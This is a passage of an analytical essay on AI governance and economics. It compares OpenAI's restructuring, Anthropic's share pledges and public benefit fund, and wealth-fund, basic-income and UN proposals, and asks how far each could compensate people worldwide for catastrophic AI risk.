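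OpenAI abolished the limits on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can replace the company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. All own the same kind of stock. At a company valuation of $500 billion, the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion.

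The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It will get these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price is above that level, the more it will get. If OpenAI issued no new shares in the meantime, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the extra shares "significant" without giving a number.

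In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, announced that the OpenAI Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment in two areas (Taylor, 2025). The first is health, beginning with open medical datasets and funding for scientists. The second is "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI, much as cybersecurity protects power grids and hospitals. He set no deadline for spending the money.

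New medicines might lengthen the life of the girl in Azerbaijan, and work on resilience might reduce the risk she faces. In Jones's model, a longer life can offset a risk that no amount of cash could. But she has no claim to the medicines or the resilience work, and the Foundation could spend the whole $25 billion without any of it reaching her village.

### What the nonprofit gave up

A simple model shows how the two arrangements differ. Let *K* be the most that investors and employees could receive in total under the old limits, and let *V* be the value of the company. The nonprofit used to get nothing until *V* reached *K*, and *V* − *K* after that. It now gets about 0.26*V*, whatever the company is worth. The old terms pay more when

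*V* − *K* > 0.26*V*, or *V* > *K*/0.74.

The table assumes that *K* is $1 trillion, which is only an illustration, because outsiders don't know the true figure.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Nonprofit's share under the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
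| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, but worse if AGI transforms the economy. The second case matters most for compensation, because only enormous sums come near the price of a catastrophic risk. Divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, the $19 trillion from the old terms would be about $2,300 each, more than the $1,800 price of a 1% risk for someone living on $1,000 a year. The new terms would provide about $630 each, roughly a third of that price.

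Even a small chance of transformation makes the old terms worth more on average. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of ending up worth $1 trillion and a 10% chance of being worth $20 trillion. The nonprofit's average share would be $1.9 trillion under the old terms and about $750 billion under the new ones. The old terms would be worth more as long as the chance of the larger outcome was above about 2%.

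The model leaves out the warrant, which would raise the Foundation's share if the company grew more than tenfold, and sales of new shares to other investors, which would reduce it. It also leaves out growth in *K*. If *K* had risen by 20% a year from $1 trillion in 2025, it would have reached $6.2 trillion by 2035, and the old terms would then have paid more only if OpenAI was worth over $8.4 trillion.

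The girl might also have good reason to prefer the smaller share. Under the old terms, the nonprofit had to wait until investors reached their limits, possibly until after the most dangerous period. The Foundation can sell shares and spend the money now, while she is alive and bearing the risk.

### Did the nonprofit sell too cheaply?

OpenAI made the change mainly because it needed capital. Shortly before the deal, it argued that the new structure would let it raise the money its mission required while giving the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from OpenAI's 2019 partnership with Microsoft. Investors also pressed for the change. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had warned that a planned $40 billion funding round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by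 the end of 2025.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason in a letter to employees in May 2025. He wrote that the limits had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. Competition does make an extreme profit less likely for any one company. But an investor who is sure that a company will never reach its limit loses nothing by accepting it. The pressure to remove the limit suggests that some investors saw a real chance of exceeding it, especially later investors, who had lower limits.

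Critics mostly accepted that OpenAI needed money but objected to the price its nonprofit was getting for its stake. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, pointed out in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to the company's future profits. Counting those rights, he put the whole company's value at well over $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his estimate that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. In his view, the nonprofit was selling the chance that AGI goes well, which could be worth trillions.

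OpenAI's answer is the warrant, which pays out in that case. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks the holdings in the Foundation's accounts at the end of 2025 into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares. If those rights are the warrant, it made the holding roughly 19% more valuable, as though the Foundation owned 31% of the company instead of 26%, which is still well short of half.

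The Foundation's directors approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. But nearly all of them also joined the new company's board, so almost the same people were responsible for both sides of the deal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated changes before it closed, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, has fought its turn towards profit in court. Outsiders can't calculate whether the price was fair without knowing *K* or how likely the directors thought an enormous *V* was. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger for the outcomes in which AGI succeeds, since the public's share of a very large fortune fell from nearly all of it to about a quarter.

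### How much has the Foundation spent?

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it owned at the end of the year. This ratio is a poor measure of its generosity, because the Foundation had held its shares for only two months by then.

Its spending has risen quickly since then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) mentions a March 2026 plan to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That plan added jobs and community programmes to the original two areas. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report.

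At that pace the $25 billion commitment would take about 17 years. US law generally requires private foundations to distribute at least 5% of their assets each year. If the OpenAI Foundation did the same, it would give away about $8 billion a year, or about one dollar per person on earth. It has some excuse for moving more slowly, since almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which aren't yet publicly traded. That excuse will weaken if OpenAI goes public in 2027, as it plans to.

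### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts their combined holdings at about 1.69 billion shares. At the $83 price of Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, 80% of those shares were worth about $112 billion.

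The founders' pledges are not legally binding, whatever their size. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, quotes the company describing them to investors as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have yet to decide when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, so it is too early to judge them by what they have given.

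The founders could also keep the pledge without losing control. They vote together through a separate company, and each remains a member, with a say in how it votes, while holding at least 2% of their shares from the offering.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay with an argument about inequality rather than risk. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and warned of a concentration of wealth "that will break society".

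About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each share a newer employee pledges, so an engineer who joined early could pledge $100,000 and send $400,000 to charity. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion.

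Much of this money will take time to arrive. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put shares into donor-advised funds, which let a donor give now and choose the charities later, with no deadline for paying them. Charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope to receive some of the money, and the philosopher Peter Singer sees a rare opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. If enough employees agree with Singer, poor villages could get more than they would from an equal split among everyone on earth. But each donor will decide where their money goes, and people at risk will have no right to any of it.

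### A fund inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) introduced on the 18th. The promise depended on stockholder approval, and it is unclear whether stockholders ever gave it. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the registration statement that Anthropic filed eight days later. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares, and did not mention a vote. There appears to be no public report of a vote since. Stockholders in a private company can usually approve a decision in writing without a meeting, so they may have approved this one quietly.

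The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have only moved from the parent company to its subsidiary. Anthropic may fully intend to donate them, but it has not yet given them away. The shares legally exist, but Anthropic doesn't count them as outstanding in its accounts while its subsidiary holds them.

Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out and to whom, at least until the board approves a separate governance structure. The fund may sell its shares or give them away. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations, but it has not set a deadline for the fund's first payment or named any recipients. It has promised to publish more about the fund's governance.

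Anthropic chose this form because it allows different kinds of giving. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that a company of this kind can pay individuals in ways that an ordinary charity can't. That would be useful for compensation, since a person may be owed money for a risk without being in need. But the fund is exempt from the 5% spending rule for foundations and has to disclose less. Mittendorf described the announcement as an intention to act later. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control.

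Anthropic forgoes an immediate tax deduction when it puts shares into the fund. It can claim one only when the shares reach a public charity, which gives it a reason to pass them on but does not require it to.

The board that controls the fund has seven directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), four are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside the company. The founders have enough votes to choose the other three. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and public policy, which may make them better guardians of the fund than ordinary investors. But the trustees appoint their own successors, so the public has no vote on who they are. The fund's shares carry no ordinary vote either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together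 can overrule the trust.

Anthropic has suggested that the fund could give money to established nonprofits and directly to "specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The plan does not exclude people exposed to catastrophic risk, who would be a very large population, but Anthropic has not proposed paying them.

### A share that can grow

Anthropic's board may add up to another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offering price of $83. The price must close above the new milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the last ten days must also exceed that milestone.

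The table gives the most that the fund could hold at the first few milestones, assuming that Anthropic issues no other new shares.

| Share price | Value of Anthropic | Fund's largest share | Value per person on earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | $1.5 trillion | 5% | $9 |
| $124.50 | $2.25 trillion | 7% | $19 |
| $186.75 | $3.4 trillion | 9% | $37 |
| $280 | $5.1 trillion | 11% | $68 |

In this example the company a little more than triples in value, and the fund grows to more than seven times its original value. The rising percentage resembles the bands of a windfall clause, and the fund has the advantage that it could sell its shares early. But a windfall clause would contractually oblige a company to pay, whereas Anthropic's board can decide to add nothing when the company reaches a milestone.

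### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers impose a similar risk and have promised much less. Google DeepMind does not appear to have pledged any share of its profits or ownership to the public. Its parent company, Alphabet, could easily afford to pay people this year but has promised them nothing for the risk. DeepMind has given away valuable research, including AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. Its founders also spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

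Meta seems to have made no such pledge either, although it has let people download and run many of its models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes. They chose to do this through a limited liability company, as Anthropic later did with its fund. Their promise covers only their own shares, so Meta's other shareholders can keep everything they earn from AI.

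Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In October 2026 Musk pledged to donate some of his SpaceX shares, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips report, but xAI itself does not appear to have promised the public a share of its gains.

These gaps matter because the girl faces the combined risk from every developer. If Anthropic paid her fairly for the danger it creates, she would still have a claim against Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A 5% pledge would add about $6 per person for every $1 trillion a developer is worth.

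### What the promises are worth per person

The table divides each promise equally among 8.2 billion people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed an equal split, but the per-person figures show how large the promises are compared with the number of people at risk. Each figure is a one-time payment.

| Promise | Total value | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's original 26% stake | $130 billion | $16 |
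| OpenAI Foundation's shares and share rights at the end of 2025 | $167 billion | $20 |
| OpenAI Foundation's first spending commitment | $25 billion | $3 |
| Anthropic's fund, at 5% of the company's offering value | $75 billion | $9 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge, at the offering price | $112 billion | $14 |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match, at the offering price | $66 billion | $8 |
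| Anthropic's claimed 20%, at the offering value | $300 billion | $37 |

The $25 billion would come out of the Foundation's holdings, so it isn't an extra sum. Anthropic's 20% likewise includes its fund, the founders' pledge and the employees' programme. Those three add up to about $250 billion, or $31 per person, somewhat less than 20% of the company. Anthropic calls its 20% figure rough and hasn't published a breakdown, so the gap may come from rounding or from outsiders' estimates of what employees have pledged.

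All these values change with share prices. Anthropic's stock swung by more than $30 in its first three days of trading, and each $10 move in the price changes the fund's value by about $1 per person.

Together, the Foundation's $167 billion and Anthropic's $300 billion come to about $57 per person worldwide. Under the fair-bet formula, $57 would compensate someone who lives on $1,000 a year for a risk of death of about 1 in 3,000, and an American for a risk of about 1 in 250,000. Even if the whole sum went to the poorest 800 million people, each would get about $580, less than a third of the $1,800 needed to compensate for a 1% risk.

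Growth could close the gap for the poorest people only if it were extraordinary. If Anthropic's board added the full 2% to its fund at every milestone and the fund divided everything equally, each person's share would first reach $1,800 at the tenth milestone. The fund would then own 25% of a company worth about $86 trillion, nearly three-quarters of what the world economy produced in 2025.

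## Would a public wealth fund or basic income pay for the risk?

The shares that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic hold or have pledged for the public good are worth about $57 per person on earth, and nobody has a right to any of them. A government could take far more and give every citizen a legal claim to it. It could set up a public wealth fund that owned part of the AI companies, or pay a universal basic income from such a fund or from ordinary taxes.

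### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has had a public wealth fund since 1976. The state puts part of its oil income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money around the world, and residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, values the fund at $91 billion and gives the 2026 dividend as $1,200. The amount varies a great deal, and residents got more than $3,200 in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025.

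The dividend is a small part of what the fund pays out. State law lets legislators withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and they spend most of that on schools, roads and other government costs. A dividend of $1,200 for just over 600,000 people costs about $730 million, which is 0.8% of the fund.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger fund. Under his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would have to give the government half its shares as a one-time tax. A company with other businesses, such as Alphabet, would have to split them off so that the public owned half of only the AI business.

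*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, uses current share prices to estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Each year the fund would send 5% of its market value to the Treasury. At the estimated value, that is $350 billion a year, or $1,023 per person if divided among about 342 million Americans.

That figure assumes the whole payout goes to individuals. The bill also lets the government spend it on health care, education and housing, and Alaska's experience suggests that most of it could go to public services. If Americans received 0.8% of their fund each year, as Alaskans do, each person would get about $164.

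To keep paying out 5% without shrinking, the fund would need to earn 5% a year after inflation. Many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund would have to raise most of the money by selling shares. If it sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to 30% after ten years. Share prices would also probably drop once investors thought the bill might pass, so the fund may start with less than $7 trillion.

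The shares would carry votes. According to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, a seven-member commission would use those votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and one seat would go to an expert in AI safety. Americans would therefore get both money and some control over the danger, the combination that voters in Gyeongju accepted.

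The bill is not close to becoming law. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no cosponsors. Congress does not appear to have voted on it since. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it. If it passed, AI companies would almost certainly challenge it in court.

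### Shares as a gift

OpenAI also called for a public wealth fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals it published in April 2026. Gardels explains in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the fund would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. The proposals are not binding, and OpenAI describes them there as "intentionally early and exploratory".

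A more definite offer emerged that summer. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, while Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1% to 5%. OpenAI hoped other developers would hand over similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

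The table compares these offers with the Sanders plan. It values OpenAI at $850 billion, roughly what private investors thought it was worth at the time, and assumes each fund pays out 5% a year.

| Stake | Value | Value per American | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | $25 | $1.24 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $124 | $6.21 |
| 5% of every company that the Sanders bill covers | $700 billion | $2,050 | $102 |
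| 50% of every company that the Sanders bill covers | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,023 |

Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, so the company had an obvious reason to want the government's support.

President Trump likes the idea of public stakes in AI but has not published a plan. In February 2025 he suggested a national wealth fund, but Schena finds that his administration has made little progress on it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he began discussing voluntary stakes that would make Americans partners in the AI "revolution". According to Fortune, the White House has not said how much it wants to own or how it would use the shares. Howard Lutnick,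 the commerce secretary, supports a national fund, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, would rather put the shares into "Trump accounts", federal investment accounts for children.

The government already owns 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, acquired under a law that subsidises chip production. That law doesn't cover AI developers, and Axios expects a deal with them would need an act of Congress. Schena adds that the income from the government's existing shares has no specific use. Unless Congress wrote new rules, Americans would have no more claim to OpenAI's dividends than they now have to Intel's. OpenAI and the government do not appear to have reached an agreement.

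### From cash to computing power

Sam Altman proposed taking far more than 5%. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", he suggested that large companies give a national fund 2.5% of their market value every year, in shares. Landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every adult would receive a yearly payment in money and shares, which Altman estimated would reach about $13,500 within a decade if companies and land doubled in value.

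If the public kept all the shares from that levy, it would own nearly 5% of each company after two years and 22% after ten. After 28 years it would own half, as much as Sanders wants to take at once. The levy never became law, and OpenAI's reported offer is roughly the stake the public would have received in the levy's first two years.

Altman also helped fund one of the largest American trials of regular cash payments. The nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. Those who got the larger sum spent more on food, rent and transport. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about $1,500 a year less, excluding the payments. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement faded, and the researchers found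 no clear gain in physical health.

The trial is good evidence that most people keep working when they receive a modest income for a few years. It can't show what would happen if everyone received one, or if there were few jobs to go back to. The researchers also didn't expose anyone to a danger in return for the money, so we can't infer from the results whether people would think such a payment fair. Receiving $12,000 a year did not make these young Americans measurably healthier. That weakens the case that money could offset the risk from AGI by protecting people from other dangers, though the same amount might improve health more in a village without a clinic.

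In a 2024 interview, Altman imagined giving everyone a share of the computing power that runs a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate to cancer research. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that he now favours this "universal basic compute" over a fixed cash payment. The shares would become more valuable as AI became more useful, so people would benefit without anyone having to vote for an increase. But they could lose value if computing power became plentiful and cheap, and someone who needed food would have to sell her share before she could buy any.

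Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income" paid through federal government cheques. He argues that robots will produce so much that the payments won't cause inflation. That could be right if production rises before the payments begin, but people would then have to wait for the money. Musk hasn't named an amount or a tax to fund it, and he has made the proposal only in public statements.

### What Amodei would do

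Dario Amodei prefers taxes, and in January 2026 he argued for a progressive tax system, possibly with a special tax on AI companies' profits. He warned billionaires that if they opposed a good version, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob" (Fortune, 2026). In June he suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a basic income could be funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, the profit people make when they sell investments. But he would turn to a basic income only if AI permanently reduced the demand for human work.

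His company is more cautious still. In the economic framework it published alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) lists basic income and wealth funds among the measures that might become necessary if unemployment passed its historical peak, but adds that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. The summary of Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as having proposed a national fund, but Anthropic published the idea in a collection that it said did not necessarily represent its positions.

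Anthropic now supports expanding the federal accounts for children. It wants them to cover all working-age adults eventually, and to hold shares in AI companies as well as index funds, which buy a small piece of every company on a list. Adding AI shares may make less difference than it seems. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* points out that seven technology companies with large investments in AI already make up about a third of the S&P 500, a list of the biggest companies on the US stock market.

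Amodei's proposals are not law, except for the existing children's accounts. Anthropic has offered to help pay for the policies it recommends and has committed $200 million to research on them.

### Forty thousand dollars for everyone

All of these plans are for Americans. The most ambitious figure for the whole world comes from Bostrom and colleagues, who thought a far richer economy could pay everyone $40,000 a year from 5% of its output.

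Giving $40,000 to each of the roughly 7.6 billion people alive in 2017 would cost $304 trillion. If that is 5% of world output, total output must be about $6,080 trillion. The world produced about $81 trillion in 2017 at market exchange rates, so the economy would have to be about 75 times larger. Adjusted for lower prices in poor countries, 2017 output was about $120 trillion, and the economy would have to be only about 50 times larger.

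An increase of that size would take more than 130 years at 3% annual growth, just over 40 years at 10%, and about 15 years at 30%. So the $40,000 is success-contingent compensation, because it depends on AGI, or something equally powerful, having already succeeded.

A smaller version could start before AGI. Five per cent of the world's 2025 output, shared equally, would give each of 8.2 billion people about $710 a year. Someone who lives on $1,000 a year would receive the $1,800 price of a 1% risk in two and a half years. An American would need 200 years to receive the American price. The world could therefore afford to compensate its poorest people for a small risk today, but no institution can tax the whole world to raise the money, and national governments would have to give up a share of their income mostly to benefit foreigners.

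### Lost wages and the risk of death

Supporters of these schemes mostly want to replace lost wages. Musk presents his cheques as a remedy for unemployment, and Anthropic would use the unemployment rate to decide when to start most kinds of help. Suppose AI carried a 5% risk of catastrophe next year while unemployment stayed at 4%. Under Anthropic's framework, Americans could expect capital accounts and some help changing jobs, but the risk would not entitle them to anything more.

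Sanders argues more broadly that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge and creative work. This argument is close to one of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's reasons for sharing benefits, and it would apply even if AI were perfectly safe. Under the bill, a developer would still owe half its shares if its AGI were equally profitable but endangered no one. So the $1,023 includes no separate payment for risk, although Sanders also wants the public to have the power to slow AI down.

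If Americans did treat the whole sum as payment for risk, it would cover only a small one. At $14.2 million for a statistical life, $1,023 is the fair price of a 1-in-14,000 chance of dying that year, which is somewhat lower than an American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident. Compensation for a 1% chance would cost about 140 times as much. The dividend would also replace few wages. Prospect notes that US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, and $350 billion is 3% of that.

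The bill also would not charge companies according to the danger they create. A maker of advanced warehouse robots could owe half its stock, while a laboratory working on superintelligence with nothing yet to sell would owe nothing. A basic income funded by a higher capital gains tax would match the danger even less closely, because someone who sold shares in a supermarket would help pay for it.

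These schemes do better on timing. The Sanders fund could start paying soon after the bill became law, while people were still bearing the risk, and its payments would not depend on AGI succeeding first. A basic income could start just as early. The children's accounts are much slower, because they don't open until the child is 18. A child who died in a catastrophe before then would have received nothing she could use. If the government puts $1,000 into an account at birth and it grows by 5% a year, it will hold about $2,400 when it opens.

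Even a generous US scheme would miss most of the people in danger, since only about 4% of them live there. If the Sanders fund paid everyone on earth equally, each person would get $43 a year.

### A regulator that owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company makes money when the company's share price rises, but it also decides whether the company's models are safe to release. Prospect suggests that this conflict may explain why Altman would give up 5% of OpenAI. If the stake discouraged strict regulation, it would protect the company at little cost.

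Prospect compares this with Norway, whose oil income has built a fund worth more than $390,000 per citizen. Few other public funds are large enough, per person, to cover the American price of a 1% risk. Norway has done much to protect the environment, but it still licenses oil and gas drilling in the Arctic.

The conflict would be sharper under the Sanders plan, because voters would see it in their own payments. Suppose safety tests went badly and the government paused development of stronger models for two years. If AI shares lost half their value, each American's payment would fall from $1,023 to about $512, and politicians who supported the pause would have to defend the cut. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* also warns that giving the government a role in the boardroom would create perverse incentives, though it focuses mainly on harm to competition.

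Sanders has tried to guard against this by requiring the commissioners to promote public safety. But they must also promote the fund's financial solvency, and the bill's summary does not specify which duty takes priority. The best argument for his plan is that a fund that owned half of every large developer would have less reason to let them race. A shareholder in one company may fear that a delay will help its rivals, but the fund would own half of those rivals too.

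A government could reduce the conflict by gradually selling its AI shares and buying other assets, as Alaska does with its oil money. Payments would then depend less on the AI industry and would continue if AI companies failed. OpenAI's proposal for a diversified fund would have some of this advantage. But each sale would also give up shareholder votes, and so some of the public's control over the danger. Taxing the companies instead would not completely remove the conflict, because a government that relies on taxes from AI profits also loses money when it slows the industry down.

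### Buying a share of AGI

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more AGI companies sell shares to investors all over the world, including governments that might otherwise be rivals. Each company's home government would still regulate it and could stop unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise it or single it out for punitive taxes. A levy like Sanders's would therefore break the model's rules.

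Bostrom's main reason is that property rights already work fairly well. A foreign pension fund that owns shares has a legal claim that courts know how to handle, whereas a new world body for AGI might take years to set up and might never attract powerful countries. Wide ownership would also give those countries a reason to want the company to succeed. He notes that the present system is already close to this model, and it has moved closer since Anthropic went public.

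Bostrom also argues that open investment would spread the gains more evenly than an American government project would. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates that it is between 0.90 and 0.92 for global share ownership. If the United States nationalised AGI and divided it equally among its citizens, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because the other 96% of the world's people would own nothing.

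That is a fair point against nationalisation, but it doesn't make open investment a form of compensation. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal ownership is across the whole population, so it can improve while the poorest still own nothing. For someone who lives on $1,000 a year, one Anthropic share at the offering price of $83 would cost a month's income. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, though he thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives.

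He suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people who can't afford them. The girl's own country, Azerbaijan, could do this through its State Oil Fund, which has more than $60 billion, or about $6,000 per citizen, and already invests in foreign companies. But the fund would have to buy AI shares at the market price with Azerbaijan's own oil money. If it pays $100 for shares worth $100, nobody has given the girl anything. She may do well if AI companies earn more than investors expect, but her country will have taken a financial risk to get that profit, and the developers will still have paid her nothing for the risk to her life.

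## What would people in poorer countries receive?

The girl in Azerbaijan is unlikely to own AI shares unless her government buys them for her, but she may well get to use AI. Developers and governments have offered poorer countries access to AI more readily than money. So far these commitments are small, and many are closer to sales than to gifts.

### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what could be shared into the resources that go into an AI model, the use of the finished model, and the money it earns. The table lists the main forms of sharing and what people need before they can benefit from each.

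| Form | What people or countries get | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Free or cheap use | A chatbot, or a connection to a model for their own software | A device, internet access and a model that works in their language |
| Open weights | A copy of the model itself, to keep and change | Computers that can run it and people who know how |
| Computing power | Time on AI chips, or the chips themselves | Engineers, data and, for chips, reliable electricity |
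| Training | Courses, research grants and university partnerships | Jobs at home that use the skills |
| A share of revenue | Cash, company shares or grants from a fund | A way to receive the money |

Most of these forms of benefit-sharing achieve little alone. Free computing power doesn't help a university with no engineers, and training engineers doesn't help a country much if they leave. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

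Money is more flexible than access to AI because people can spend it on AI or medicine, and they can't easily exchange a free chatbot for medicine. But access can cost the giver much less than it is worth to the recipient. If a year's use of a model costs $5 to provide but is worth $50 to a nurse, giving her access does ten times as much good as giving her the $5.

Dennis and colleagues find three kinds of motive behind calls for sharing. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster and workers to share the gains from automation. Others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. Powerful states may also share AI to win allies and customers, or to reward countries that join safety agreements. None of these motives is to compensate people for risk. A government that wants allies, for example, will favour the countries whose support it needs, even though AGI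 endangers people in every country.

The earlier *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving the job to a single body, a partnership between governments and companies called the "Frontier AI Collaborative". Allan Dafoe, one of the co-authors, worked at Google DeepMind by then. Member states would pool their money, and the Collaborative would buy access from leading developers or pay them to build what poorer countries lacked. It would supply the models at fair prices and help with training and infrastructure. One precedent was Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries.

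Ho and colleagues doubted that the Collaborative, which nobody has yet set up, would effectively promote development, because the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone".

### The UN's proposed fund

The closest current plan is a Global Fund for AI, which a UN advisory body recommended in September 2024. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests starting the fund with $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would focus on countries with almost no AI capacity. Over two to four years, it would help a group of them acquire some computing power, local data, trained people and the ability to adapt existing models.

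All contributions would be voluntary. Governments and charities would provide most of the money. Large technology companies might add 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions, or 1 to 5 cents on a $100 purchase.

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He called this less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company (UN News, 2026). In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). The fund does not appear to have opened since. The UN's progress page marks one milestone as complete, the delivery of the 2025 report (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*).

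Guterres is stepping down after ten years, as *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes. His successor will probably have to raise the money. Interest in AI is widespread at the UN. In the general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But that month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so a large American contribution to a UN fund looks unlikely.

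Even the full $3 billion would come to about $4 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. Under the fair-bet formula, $4 compensates someone who lives on $1,000 a year for a catastrophe risk of roughly 1 in 42,000.

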